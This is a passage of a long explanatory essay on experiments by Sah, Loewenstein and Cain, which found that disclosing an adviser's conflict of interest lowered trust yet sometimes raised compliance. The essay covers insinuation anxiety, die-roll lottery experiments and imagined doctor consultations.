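# Why people may follow advice more after a conflict of interest is disclosed: insinuation anxiety and its remedies

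## What is disclosing a conflict of interest supposed to do?

A financial adviser recommends an investment fund to a client and discloses, as the rules require, that she will earn a commission if he buys it. The disclosure is supposed to make him trust the recommendation a little less and feel free to turn it down. The researchers Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain ran experiments that put people in similar positions. Participants did trust the advice less after a disclosure, but in several of the experiments they followed it more often. One proposed reason is insinuation anxiety, the client's worry that refusing the advice will suggest to the adviser that he thinks she is biased.

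An adviser has a conflict of interest when her duty to the recipient of the advice competes with her own gain. The gain is often money, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) also counts power and status. Its examples include the credit-rating agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities for issuers who could hire and fire them. An adviser with a conflict need not be corrupt, because much of the bias that conflicts produce is unconscious, and advisers who want to be impartial often don't know how biased they are (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013, *The Burden of Disclosure*). The advice need not be bad either, since a fund that pays the adviser a commission may still suit the client. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) complains that much of the earlier research failed to separate having a conflict from giving bad advice. In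 this literature, disclosure means informing the recipient that the conflict exists. Hearing about the commission tells the client something about the adviser's incentives, but not whether the fund is any good.

Trust also differs from compliance. Trust is the recipient's stated belief that the adviser put the recipient's interests first, while compliance is choosing what the adviser recommended, whether or not the recipient trusts the advice. The two usually occur together, and some researchers define trust as a kind of behavior. Sah and colleagues do not, because people cooperate for many reasons besides trust. They instead ask recipients whether they agree that "My advisor prioritized my best interests." Counting compliance as trust would make it impossible to find that people complied more without trusting more.

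### The standard reasoning

Disclosure should protect the client by letting him discount the adviser's claims. Suppose the adviser predicts that her fund will return 8 percent a year, and the client expects 6 percent from an ordinary index fund. If he doesn't know about her commission, he buys her fund. Once she discloses it, he reasons that advisers on commission overstate returns by about 3 percentage points, so he treats her prediction as 5 percent. The index fund now looks better, and since nothing stops him from declining her fund, he does.

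Disclosure is also supposed to change the adviser's behavior. If clients discount everything a conflicted adviser says, even her honest forecasts carry less weight, so she has a reason to give up the commission or at least offer some credible assurance that it doesn't sway her. Loewenstein and colleagues grant that disclosure would probably work if people were perfectly rational and informed. They add that when disclosure of health and safety information has helped, the benefit has come more from changes in the disclosers' conduct than from anything readers did.

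For disclosure to help the client, he has to understand the bias and correct for it by the right amount, and he has to be able to act on his doubt. Sah and colleagues call both "surprisingly difficult."

To correct the adviser's forecast by the right amount, the client needs what Loewenstein and colleagues call a mental model of the adviser, some idea of how much a commission of that size sways a person like her. If she overstates by only 1 point, not the 3 he subtracted, her fund will return 7 percent and he has rejected the better investment. If she overstates by 3 and he subtracts 1, he buys the worse one. Few clients have such a model, which must also account for how disclosing affects the adviser's next piece of advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that advisers may exaggerate more once they have given a warning.

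People's actual responses vary widely. They tend to anchor on the figure they were given and adjust too little, though some overcorrect and others see no need to adjust. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of patients in cancer research trials in which more than 90 percent had little or no worry about financial ties between researchers or their institutions and drug companies. Patients will often accept that such ties sway doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being swayed.

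The experiments on insinuation anxiety are about why it is difficult to act on the doubt, even though this looks like the easier requirement because it seems to require only saying no.

### What the client learns, and what his refusal now means

When the adviser discloses her commission, the client learns about it, and each knows that the other knows. Before the disclosure, refusing her advice could have meant that he disliked risk or was content with his investments. Now it can also imply that he thinks the commission has biased her judgment, and insinuation anxiety makes him want to avoid implying that. Both also know that his refusal will cost her money, so the disclosure can sound like a request for a favor. Sah and colleagues call the resulting pressure the panhandler effect.

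Sah and colleagues distinguish between the informational and social components of a disclosure, which lead to different predictions. If learning that the adviser earns a commission lowers trust, it should do so by about the same amount whoever tells the client. If the pressure comes from hearing it from the adviser herself, it should ease when someone else tells the client. Information alone doesn't explain why trust would fall while compliance rises, because a client who only learned something discouraging about the advice should follow it less. When trust and compliance rise together, social pressure isn't needed as an explanation, since the client may have taken the admission as a sign of honesty or professional standing.

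The idea that disclosure can put pressure on people to follow advice was published before most of the evidence for it. Loewenstein and colleagues described this pressure in 2011, in a six-page paper in the *American Economic Review* that drew on an unpublished manuscript from the previous year. They called the combination of lower trust and greater pressure to comply the "burden of disclosure," named both insinuation anxiety and the panhandler effect as causes, and gave some early figures. The full experiments behind those figures were published in 2013, in a paper that attributes the pressure to the panhandler effect. Insinuation anxiety did not get its own experiments until *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019), in which Sah, Loewenstein and Cain noted that earlier summary papers had introduced the concept only briefly.

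### Why regulators and advisers like disclosure

*Disclosure* (2019), by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators ASIC and AFM, sets out the traditional assumption that consumers who have the right information will protect themselves from harmful products and buy suitable ones, and that firms will have to compete for them. On that assumption, policymakers made disclosure their default response wherever they thought firms knew more than their customers. It also has political appeal. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider, fierce critics of the practice, observe that mandated disclosure suits every ideology and that companies prefer it to other kinds of regulation, so legislatures sometimes pass it unanimously. Advisers have a reason to favor it too, because they can keep their commissions by adding one sentence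 to their advice.

Regulators no longer rely only on disclosure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires investment firms to give ordinary investors a brief summary that covers fees and conflicts of interest. But the SEC says its conduct standard for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, "cannot be satisfied through disclosure alone," and brokers must sometimes reduce or eliminate the conflict itself. ASIC and AFM likewise conclude that disclosure is necessary but often not enough.

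Much of the general criticism of disclosure, though, concerns people who never take the information in. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe mortgage borrowers who receive at least 50 different forms at closing, which can total more than a hundred pages. ASIC and AFM cite research in which 20 percent of Australians who had taken out a new home insurance policy or considered switching said they had read the main disclosure document. Insinuation anxiety, by contrast, can only affect a client who has heard and understood the disclosure, so a shorter or clearer statement would not obviously relieve it and could conceivably make it worse.

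### How to read the measures

Most of the evidence on trust and pressure comes from agreement scales. Recipients rate their agreement with a statement from 1, "strongly disagree," to 5, "strongly agree," and researchers compare the average answers of two groups. In the first experiment of *Insinuation Anxiety*, 112 people recruited online imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor recommend a clinical trial. Some of them also heard him say that he would receive a referral fee. Average trust across three statements was 4.02 without the disclosure and 3.68 with it. To measure insinuation anxiety, the experiment used a statement about worrying that a refusal would make the doctor feel suspected of bias. Average agreement was 2.41 without the disclosure and 3.13 with it.

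Trust was lower, but at 3.68 the average patient still leaned towards trusting the doctor. Average worry rose from the disagreeing side of the scale to only just past the midpoint. Trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers scatter around the average, and worry rose by about two thirds of one. These are moderate shifts in the group averages, and many individuals in either group will have answered like people in the other.

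Compliance is easier to read when people make an actual choice, because it then comes as a percentage. The thing to watch is whom the percentage counts. In the first experiment of Sah and colleagues, recipients chose between two prize lotteries, and the conflicted advisers gained only if the recipient took the worse one, lottery B. Counting every recipient with a conflicted adviser, 42 percent took B when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict and 76 percent when the adviser disclosed it, a rise of 34 percentage points. Counting only those whose adviser actually recommended B, the figures are 53 and 81 percent. (The 2011 paper gives 52 and 81.)

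The narrower count fits the meaning of compliance better, since nobody can comply with advice they didn't get, but the wider count allows a cleaner comparison. The researchers assigned disclosure at random, but the advisers decided what to recommend, and sorting pairs by that decision can disturb the balance that random assignment created between the groups. Here both counts show a difference in the same direction, so the choice between them matters little. For the wider count, the researchers report a p-value of .001, meaning that if disclosure made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about once in a thousand such experiments.

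A mediation analysis tests whether one thing affects another through something in between, in this case whether disclosure changed people's choices by making them feel pressured. Sah and colleagues first confirmed that disclosure made recipients more likely to choose B. They then confirmed that it raised a pressure score, which combined wanting to help the adviser with discomfort at turning the recommendation down. When they put disclosure and pressure into a single statistical model of the choice, the estimated effect of disclosure itself fell from 1.32 to 0.72 and was no longer clearly different from zero, while pressure still predicted what people chose. This means that if we know how much pressure a recipient reported, also knowing whether the adviser disclosed does little to help predict which lottery the recipient chose.

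That is what one would expect if pressure caused the effect, but it doesn't prove it. The experimenters could randomize disclosure but not how much pressure people felt. The recipients also filled in the survey after choosing, so someone who had just taken the worse lottery might have reported pressure partly to explain the choice to himself. Experiments that change the pressure directly, for instance by letting people choose in private, are better evidence about the cause.

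Mediation is even harder to interpret when two effects oppose each other. In the recorded-doctor experiment, stated willingness to follow the advice was 3.48 without the disclosure and 3.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain suggest that lower trust reduced compliance while insinuation anxiety increased it, and that the two may have offset each other. Their mediation analysis fits that account. But the result would look the same if neither feeling had much effect on people's decisions, and *Insinuation Anxiety* itself warns that mediation models have limits when there is no overall effect to explain.

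## Do people follow bad advice more often once the adviser admits a stake in it?

The patients in the recorded-doctor experiment made only hypothetical choices. In the die-roll experiments that Sah and colleagues published in 2013, people chose between real prizes, and most of the conflicted advisers recommended the worse ones. Experiments 1, 2 and 6 tested the effect of an adviser disclosing her conflict directly to the recipient. In all three, recipients followed the advice more often after disclosure, although they reported trusting the adviser less.

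### Two lotteries and a stranger

The 240 participants in Experiment 1 were people in Pittsburgh who saw a poster offering a chance to win prizes and came to a truck parked nearby. They were a cross-section of the adult public, with an average age of about 45. The researchers randomly assigned half to be advisers and half to be recipients.

The adviser went into the truck and read a form that listed the prizes in two lotteries. In each lottery, a player rolls a die and wins the prize with that number. Lottery A offered a $20 Amazon voucher, two $5 gift cards, two chocolate bars and a can of store-brand cola. Lottery B offered three $5 cards or vouchers, two chocolate bars and a can of Coke. Not counting the snacks, an average roll was worth about $5 in A and $2.50 in B. In a pilot study with 49 other people and no advisers, 98 percent preferred A. On average, they said they would spend $30.02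 of an imaginary $100 on A and $10.53 on B.

Each adviser circled the lottery she recommended and wrote down her reasons before she met the recipient. Some advisers had no conflict of interest and would get a roll of their own whatever the recipient chose. The others would get a roll only if the recipient chose B, and could then choose either lottery for themselves. Some of these conflicted advisers had to copy onto the form a statement that they would get a roll if the recipient chose B and nothing if he chose A, "so it is in my interest that you choose die B." The rest had instructions not to mention the conflict.

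The recipient waited outside, knowing only that he would choose between two die rolls. The adviser, a stranger to him, came out and handed him the form, which showed all twelve prizes, her recommendation, her reasons and any disclosure. He circled A or B while she watched. The researchers then separated the pair. He answered a survey, rolled his die, collected his prize and left before she rolled hers. Staff stayed within earshot to make sure no one arranged to share prizes. If sharing had been possible, a pair might sensibly have picked B together, since only B gave them two rolls.

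When the advisers had no conflict of interest, 25 of the 27 recommended A, and 93 percent of recipients took it. Among advisers with a conflict, 77 percent of those who did not disclose it and 88 percent of those who did recommended B, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure raised the share of recipients who took B from 42 to 76 percent. Among recipients advised to take B, the share rose from 53 percent (21 of 40) to 81 percent (29 of 36).

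Even the 53 percent compliance without disclosure is high for a lottery that almost nobody in the pilot wanted. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, takes this as a sign that merely giving advice has some influence on a decision. Disclosure should have weakened that influence, but compliance went up. Each additional person who took B gave up about $2.50 in expected winnings, so disclosure cost the average recipient about 85 cents.

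Advisers who disclosed their stake reported recommending B about as strongly as those who didn't. Because these are self-reports, the disclosing advisers may still have argued harder for B, and Cain and colleagues had found that advisers may exaggerate more after giving a warning. Disclosing also seemed to change how advisers felt about what they were doing. Those who disclosed rated their advice as more honest than the others did (3.97 against 3.42 on the five-point scale), although they also thought their recipients were less comfortable refusing it.

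The advisers also chose lotteries for themselves. When the recipient had followed the recommendation to take B, 33 percent of advisers who hadn't disclosed their interest took A, compared with 62 percent of those who had. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers who hadn't disclosed stayed with B as if to persuade themselves that they hadn't misled anyone, while the others felt free to take the better prizes because they had given a warning. In Experiment 2 the figures were 44 and 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

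### Larger prizes, and a prize only the adviser knew about

In Experiment 2, the researchers recruited 124 people, mostly students, outside a university center in Durham, North Carolina, and gave every adviser a conflict of interest. The top prize in lottery A was now a $50 Amazon voucher. The gift cards and vouchers added up to $75 in A and $45 in B, so choosing B cost a recipient about $5 on average. Thirty percent of recipients chose B when there was no disclosure, compared with 75 percent when there was one. The researchers think that fewer people chose B without a disclosure than in Experiment 1 because A was now more attractive. If they are right, the better alternative helped recipients resist bad advice only when they hadn't heard a disclosure.

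In both of these experiments, the recipient could read everything the adviser knew about the prizes. Real advisers usually know more than their clients, so in Experiment 6, with 132 people at the same university center, the researchers gave the adviser private knowledge. Anyone who rolled a six would win a "mystery gift," which only the adviser knew was one Twix bar in lottery A and two in lottery B. She could say whatever she liked about the gift, and the recipient would find out the truth only if he rolled a six. Without a disclosure, 55 percent of recipients chose B, compared with 82 percent when the adviser disclosed her stake.

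The table compares the three experiments. In each cell, the first figure is for recipients who received no disclosure and the second is for those who received one. All ratings are on the five-point agreement scale and come from recipients whose adviser recommended B.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (higher stakes) | Experiment 6 (mystery gift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took B, all recipients | 42% → 76% | 30% → 75% | 55% → 82% |
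| Took B, if advised to | 53% → 81% | 36% → 82% | 64% → 87% |
| Trust | 3.35 → 2.86 | 3.12 → 2.48 | 3.43 → 2.47 |
| Wanted to help the adviser | 3.03 → 3.44 | 2.84 → 3.54 | 3.07 → 3.67 |
| Uncomfortable refusing | 2.57 → 3.14 | 2.44 → 3.39 | not asked |

All of these differences are statistically significant by the conventional standard (p < .05). The fall in trust in Experiment 1 is the least certain of the main results. When the researchers included everyone who had a conflicted adviser, trust fell only from 3.33 to 2.98 (p = .07).

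Trust fell furthest in Experiment 6, by almost one point. That makes sense because recipients had to take the adviser's word about the mystery gift, and they had just learned that the adviser had a reason to mislead them. They were still more likely to choose B than recipients who had heard no disclosure.

The private knowledge in this experiment was about a chocolate bar, though, which is far less than what a surgeon knows and a patient doesn't. According to Sah's review, greater expertise did not eliminate the effect, but the experiment supports this only for a very small advantage in knowledge. Sah and colleagues expect that with more expert advisers, more people would comply even without a disclosure. That would leave less room for a disclosure to increase compliance.

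### Did recipients know which lottery was better?

In Experiments 1 and 2, recipients had all the prizes on the sheet in front of them, so they probably didn't take B simply because they couldn't tell which lottery was better and relied on someone who seemed to know. After choosing, they also rated A's prizes as more attractive than B's on average, by 3.68 to 3.35 in Experiment 1 and 4.07 to 3.72 in Experiment 2.

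These averages combine people who took A with people who took B, so some of those who took B may not have thought it was worse. In Experiment 1, recipients rated A's prizes 0.85 points above B's when their advisers had no conflict, but only 0.33 points above when their advisers had one. The advisers' written reasons for choosing B may have persuaded some recipients, or people who had taken B may have talked themselves into liking it before they reached the survey.

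But persuasion of this kind can't account for the effect of disclosure. If disclosure had led people to misjudge the lotteries, recipients who got one should have rated the prizes differently from those who didn't, but the ratings were similar. Personal taste doesn't explain the difference in compliance either, because the researchers assigned disclosure at random, so someone who wanted a Starbucks card was equally likely to land in either group. Recipients also had full information about the prizes, so ignorance of them can't be why compliance rose.

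In Experiment 6 the recipient lacked some information and could reasonably have believed that the mystery gift made B the better lottery. But learning that the adviser would gain from B should have made him more skeptical of her advice, and less likely to follow it if he was relying on her knowledge.

### Generosity, fairness or a reward for honesty

Recipients also learned from the disclosure that the adviser would get nothing if they chose A. Those who hadn't heard this had no reason to consider her winnings. So some recipients may have followed the advice after disclosure simply out of kindness to her.

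The payoffs make this a serious alternative. In Experiment 1, choosing A gave the recipient a roll worth about $5 and the adviser nothing, while choosing B gave the recipient a roll worth $2.50 and the adviser one worth up to $5. A recipient who cared about fair shares, or about their combined winnings, had a good reason to choose B. Five of the advisers who disclosed recommended A, against their own interest, and two of their recipients chose B anyway. Those two may be examples, because fear of rejecting the adviser's recommendation can't explain why they rejected it.

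Sah and colleagues reply that people who give gladly should be content with their choice and like the person they helped. In Experiment 1, recipients who got a disclosure were less pleased with their choice than those who didn't (3.49 against 3.82), liked their adviser less (3.72 against 4.03), and felt more uncomfortable about refusing. The researchers call this reluctant altruism, in which people give because they feel they must and would have preferred to avoid the situation.

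Reluctant giving also appears in simpler experiments. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, let people quietly leave a $10 dictator game with $9, in which case the other player got nothing. About a third were willing to do so. A purely selfish player would have stayed and kept all $10, and a generous one could have kept $9 and given the other dollar away. Paying a dollar to leave makes sense for someone who doesn't want to give but would feel bad about refusing.

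However, the survey evidence for reluctance in the die-roll experiments is weaker than it first appears. In Experiment 1, the fall in liking narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056), and missed it by more when the researchers counted every recipient (p = .10). In Experiments 2 and 6, neither liking nor satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. The lower satisfaction in Experiment 1 is also ambiguous. Recipients filled in the survey before they rolled, so bad luck can't explain it, but more of those who had heard a disclosure had chosen B, which had the worse prizes. Even someone who chose B out of kindness might be a little less satisfied with those prizes.

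The questions about pressure have a similar weakness. One asked recipients whether they wanted to help the adviser by following the advice, which a generous person would agree with as readily as a reluctant one. The question about discomfort at refusing separates the two better, and reported discomfort rose clearly in Experiments 1 and 2. The researchers dropped that question from Experiment 6, so the survey there can't be used to separate willing helpers from unwilling ones.

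The mediation analyses, which test whether pressure can account for the effect of disclosure on choices, are also less convincing in the experiments after Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, adding the pressure score to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of disclosure from 2.10 to 1.50, which was still close to significant (p = .06). In Experiment 6, the estimate fell only from 1.32 to 1.11, and one of the two tests of whether disclosure worked through wanting to help was not significant. This may be partly because one or two survey questions are a crude measure of how pressured someone felt, but the results also leave room for other motives.

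Other experiments in the same paper provide better evidence against generosity and fairness as explanations. They kept the adviser's potential gain the same but changed who disclosed it or whether she was watching when the recipient chose. Recipients who only wanted her to win something should have chosen the same way each time, but compliance fell with these changes.

Recipients might instead have chosen B to reward the adviser for her honesty. This motive had a fair chance to appear, because the researchers didn't tell recipients that disclosure was required, so recipients could easily have thought it was voluntary. Yet in all three experiments, recipients who got a disclosure rated their adviser's advice about as honest as those who didn't. Advisers, however, thought that disclosing had made their advice more honest, and in Experiment 2 the gap in their self-ratings was large (3.79 with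 disclosure, 2.52 without).

The honesty question is also limited because it covered the advice and not the disclosure. A recipient might admire the adviser for admitting her interest but suspect that her recommendation was less than honest, and the two reactions could cancel out in a single rating. The survey therefore doesn't rule out some reward for candor. But trust fell in all three experiments, which is evidence against the idea that recipients complied because the disclosure had convinced them that the adviser was on their side.

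### Would it happen with more money, or with someone they knew?

In Experiment 1, a recipient who took B gave up about $2.50 on average. Many people would pay that much to avoid an awkward moment, but they might tolerate far more awkwardness to protect their pension. Sah and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and respond that even these prizes were enough to attract people to the truck, and that it would be unethical to pressure participants into bad decisions involving as much money as many real decisions do.

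Their main answer was Experiment 2, in which choosing B cost twice as much as before. The share of recipients who chose it after a disclosure hardly changed, going from 76 to 75 percent. But $5 is still a small sum, and the prizes weren't the only change, because the participants were now mostly students, with an average age of 22.

It is also unclear how much more participants felt they were giving up in Experiment 2. The difference in face value between the two sets of prizes was twice that in Experiment 1, but the difference in what people would pay for them was no larger. In the pilot for Experiment 2, people were willing to pay an average of $49.53 for A and $31.10 for B, a gap of $18.43, compared with $19.49 in the pilot for Experiment 1.

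The researchers also cite economic games, saying that most studies have found little change in behavior when the stakes rise from $10 to $100, or to several months' wages in poorer countries. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, later pooled 31 comparisons involving 3,233 people. In dictator games, players gave away a slightly smaller share when there was more money to divide, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The decline seemed to grow with the difference in stakes, to an estimated 0.44 standard deviations for a hundredfold increase, which is a moderate effect. Few of the studies used stakes above $100.

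The dictator game is a reasonable comparison for the die-roll experiments because in both, one person gives something up and the other can't retaliate. If recipients behaved like players in dictator games, higher stakes would make them somewhat less willing to take B, though many probably still would.

Evidence from the ultimatum game is less reassuring. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers even though it costs them money. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used much larger sums than earlier studies and found that rejections approached zero as the stakes rose. According to Larney and colleagues, the game took place in northeast India with stakes of up to 20,000 rupees, about 200 days' wages. Their own analysis covered only offers, so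 it has no bearing on this result about rejections.

People who reject an unfair offer give up money to make a point, and they stopped doing so once they stood to lose enough. People who take the worse lottery to avoid disappointing an adviser also accept a loss for a social reason, so they might stop too if the loss were large enough. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit how far their findings apply to real decisions. However, the experiments with unfair offers didn't involve advice or disclosure, so they can't show whether people receiving advice would behave the same way.

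They add that when a decision matters more to the client, the adviser usually has more to gain too. A doctor may receive thousands of dollars for referring a patient to a clinical trial, which gives her a stronger reason to press for it. Experiment 2 raised the stakes for both sides at once, since the adviser rolled for the same larger prizes. It therefore can't show what happens when the recipient has much more to lose but the adviser's gain stays small, which is when people would find it easiest to refuse.

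The researchers also made sure that each adviser and recipient were strangers with no reason to expect another meeting. Sah and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger on a client who has known his adviser for ten years, because he has a relationship to protect. That is plausible, but a long relationship can also change the advice. Sah and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure may make advice less biased when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly and the adviser cares about her reputation.

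The wording of the disclosure in the die-roll experiments may have made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary consultation. The recipient was told outright that the adviser would get nothing if he chose A and that it was in her interest for him to choose B, which is close to asking him for a favor. A client whose adviser says only that she earns a commission has to work out what she would like him to do.

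Outside an experiment, however, bad advice is seldom so obvious. A client who feels awkward about refusing can tell himself that the adviser is probably right. He may never learn otherwise, because a sensible investment can lose money and a poor one can do well. The recipients in Experiments 1 and 2 had no such uncertainty, yet about four in five of those whose adviser disclosed her interest and recommended B still took it.

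## Why does disclosure make advice harder to refuse?

Sah and colleagues attribute the pressure in the die-roll experiments to the panhandler effect, because a recipient who chose lottery A after a disclosure left the adviser without a prize he could have got her, while she watched. His choice implied nothing about her motives that she hadn't already told him.

A patient whose doctor mentions a referral fee probably feels no duty to add to the doctor's income, but he may dread that if he refuses the treatment, the doctor will think he suspects a financial motive. This fear is called insinuation anxiety. Either a sense of duty or insinuation anxiety could lead someone to accept advice he would rather refuse, so researchers can't tell them apart from a rise in compliance alone. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tried to separate the two in the four experiments of *Insinuation Anxiety*.

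### Seeming unhelpful and seeming distrustful

Sah and colleagues point out that people will cross the road to avoid a beggar, even though they might well give him something if he reached them. A client who hears a disclosure face to face cannot avoid the adviser in this way. The adviser will know immediately whether the client has helped her by following her advice, so he complies to avoid looking uncooperative.

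A client with insinuation anxiety wants to avoid looking distrustful. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain think it is especially awkward to suggest that a professional is biased, because people traditionally take bias for a sign of corruption. They also cite research in which doctors tended to think that conflicts of interest might sway their colleagues but not themselves. So a patient who means only that a fee could affect anybody's judgment may seem to be calling his doctor corrupt.

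Which of these pressures is stronger should depend on what people expect of the adviser. Shoppers don't much trust used-car salesmen, and they know the salesmen don't expect them to. If a salesman says he has to sell one more car to keep his job, a shopper has no new reason to worry about seeming distrustful, though the shopper may feel some pressure to help him. But if a close friend offers the shopper the car as an exceptional bargain, declining could suggest that the shopper thinks the friend puts profit ahead of friendship.

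Sah, Loewenstein and Cain expect doctors to be more like the friend. Patients generally assume a doctor is acting for their benefit, so a hint that they might help him earn a fee is out of place and may even annoy them. Real estate agents and door-to-door fundraisers are closer to the salesman. A financial adviser could be like either, depending on whether the client sees her as a professional or as someone with products to sell.

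The difference also matters when researchers measure the pressure. In the die-roll surveys, researchers asked recipients whether turning down the advice was or would have been uncomfortable, and a person could agree because of either worry. To detect insinuation anxiety, researchers have to ask specifically about the fear of appearing to suspect the adviser of bias.

### How much a refusal reveals

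Loewenstein and colleagues pointed out that a doctor who has disclosed a conflict of interest may attribute a patient's refusal to distrust, when he would otherwise have assumed an innocent reason.

Suppose a doctor recommends a trial to 100 patients without mentioning his fee, and 40 refuse. Of these, 36 dislike the risk or are happy with the drug they already take, and 4 distrust him. When a patient refuses, the doctor can therefore put the chance of distrust at 4 in 40, or 10 percent. He then recommends the trial to another 100 similar patients and discloses the fee. Again 36 refuse for ordinary reasons, but now 24 refuse because they distrust him. The chance that a refusal came from distrust is now 24 in 60, or 40 percent.

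The 36 patients with ordinary reasons are no more distrustful than before, but the doctor has four times as much reason to suspect each of them. So insinuation anxiety can affect even a patient who trusts his doctor completely, as long as he realizes that the doctor can't tell him apart from the distrustful ones.

The same arithmetic shows why a car salesman's disclosure should cause less of this worry. Suppose 90 of 100 shoppers walk away from a car, 72 of them because they distrust the salesman. Distrust accounts for 80 percent of refusals before he discloses anything. If he mentions his sales quota and two more shoppers leave out of distrust, it accounts for 74 of 92 refusals, still about 80 percent. Walking away therefore suggests distrust about as strongly as it did before the disclosure.

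The share of refusals that come from distrust changes again once patients start giving in. Suppose 12 of the 36 patients with ordinary reasons only slightly preferred their old drug, and join the trial to avoid an awkward moment. Half of the remaining 48 refusals then come from distrust, so anyone who still refuses seems more likely than before to distrust the doctor, and may feel more pressure to join. If 12 of the distrustful patients had given in instead, distrust would account for only 12 of the 48 refusals, or 25 percent, and refusing would have become easier.

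The argument holds even though real patients don't calculate like this, as long as they sense that a refusal looks different once the doctor has mentioned his fee. It also assumes that they refuse without giving a reason. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain suggest that people who are aware of the problem might offer a persuasive reason for refusing, such as being satisfied with their current drug. That should help, although a patient who distrusts the doctor can give the same reason, and the doctor may know that.

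### When discomfort outweighs the expected loss

As a simple rule, a person who feels pressure to follow advice will comply if the discomfort of refusing exceeds the loss he expects from complying. Disclosure can increase both the discomfort, by making refusal more awkward, and the expected loss, by giving him a reason to think worse of the advice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a client thinks the recommended fund will leave him $40 worse off than an index fund, and he would pay $25 to avoid the awkwardness of saying no. He refuses. The adviser then discloses her commission. He now expects to lose $60, but he would pay $80 to avoid the awkwardness, so he buys the fund. He follows the advice even though he trusts it less, an effect called the burden of disclosure.

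Before the disclosure, another of her clients expects to lose only $10 by following the advice and also puts the awkwardness of refusing at $25, so he would buy the fund. After the disclosure, he expects to lose $60 and puts the awkwardness at $50, so he refuses, as the regulators intended. If the adviser has equal numbers of clients like these two, disclosure won't change the share who follow her advice, even though all of them trust her less and find it harder to refuse.

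Sah, Loewenstein and Cain likewise say that the net effect of lower trust and greater pressure is indeterminate and will vary with the context. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with data on compliance alone, since a rise, a fall or no change would all be consistent with it. The theory is easier to test by asking people how anxious they feel, and by checking whether compliance rises in the circumstances where it should. For example, the rule implies that disclosure should increase compliance most easily when following bad advice would do little harm, because the expected loss grows with the importance of the decision, while the awkwardness of refusing need not.

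### Three imagined visits to the doctor

In three of the four experiments, participants imagined being patients and listened to a recording of a doctor. The first of these experiments used the recording with the referral fee. The patient in the story had early arthritis and had been seeing the same rheumatologist for three years, so he had a relationship to protect. Disclosure hardly changed the stated likelihood of joining the trial. But with only 112 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a fall of 0.62 points to a rise of 0.25, so the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate fall or a smaller rise.

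One possible objection is that patients felt awkward about refusing the doctor because he had chosen to disclose his conflict of interest. In Experiment 2, with 785 people recruited online, the researchers compared voluntary disclosure with disclosure required by law. Some participants heard a doctor recommend a colonoscopy earlier than the guidelines advised, and others heard one recommend minor surgery at a distant center, although a nearby hospital had treated the patient successfully before. In the versions with a disclosure, the doctor said that he was paid for every colonoscopy he performed, or that he part-owned the surgery center and would earn more if the patient went there. For some of these participants, a message in red italics explained that the law required him to say so.

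The legal requirement made no detectable difference to trust, anxiety or willingness to follow the advice. This fits the signaling account, because a patient who refuses looks just as distrustful whether the doctor chose to mention the payment or had to. It also means a doctor can't remove the awkwardness by explaining that the rules require disclosure.

Experiment 3 used a conflict that didn't involve money. The participants were 485 alumni of a university where one of the researchers worked. The doctor in the recording recommended a clinical trial and, in two versions, said he was on the research team and needed more participants to publish the results in a top journal. In the small-conflict version, he said the patient's participation would help his career but plenty of other patients were eligible. In the large-conflict version, he said the patient's participation would help him tremendously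 and the study was only a few participants short.

The table shows average answers on the five-point scale. In each cell, the first figure is for participants who heard no disclosure and the second is for those who heard one.

| | Exp. 1: referral fee | Exp. 2: voluntary | Exp. 2: required by law | Exp. 3: small conflict | Exp. 3: large conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.02 → 3.68 | 3.91 → 3.41 | 3.91 → 3.47 | 3.63 → 3.24 | 3.63 → 3.17 |
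| Insinuation anxiety | 2.41 → 3.13 | 2.28 → 2.73 | 2.28 → 2.78 | 1.98 → 2.32 | 1.98 → 2.37 |
| Wanted to help the doctor | not asked | 3.10 → 2.70 | 3.10 → 2.87 | 2.24 → 2.29 | 2.24 → 2.25 |
| Likely to follow the advice | 3.48 → 3.30 | 3.73 → 3.14 | 3.73 → 3.25 | 3.01 → 2.69 | 3.01 → 2.51 |

Every disclosure in the table lowered trust and raised insinuation anxiety by a statistically significant amount. But people's stated likelihood of following the advice stayed about the same in Experiment 1 and clearly fell in the other two experiments. Sah later included increased compliance in the burden of disclosure, but the imagined consultations show only lower trust and greater insinuation anxiety.

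The anxiety was also fairly mild. The average anxiety rating after disclosure passed the midpoint of the scale only in Experiment 1. In the other experiments, the average participant still disagreed with the statement about worrying what the doctor would think.

Some of the rise may also come from the wording of that statement, which described a worry that the doctor would believe the participant thought he was biased. People who had heard nothing about a fee had little reason to connect the doctor with bias. Those who had heard about one could at least see why the statement mentioned bias, and might have agreed with it somewhat more for that reason, without feeling much worry. The researchers could have checked this by also asking participants how nervous they would be about saying no.

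The small and large conflicts in Experiment 3 produced nearly the same results, but the two conflicts weren't very different. When 139 other people rated the doctor's self-interest on a seven-point scale, they gave the small conflict 5.42 and the large one 5.84. The results are therefore only weak evidence that patients react to the presence of a conflict and not to its size, and we can learn little from them about how patients would react to a free lunch from a drug company as opposed to a payment of $50,000.

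### Did patients want to help the doctor?

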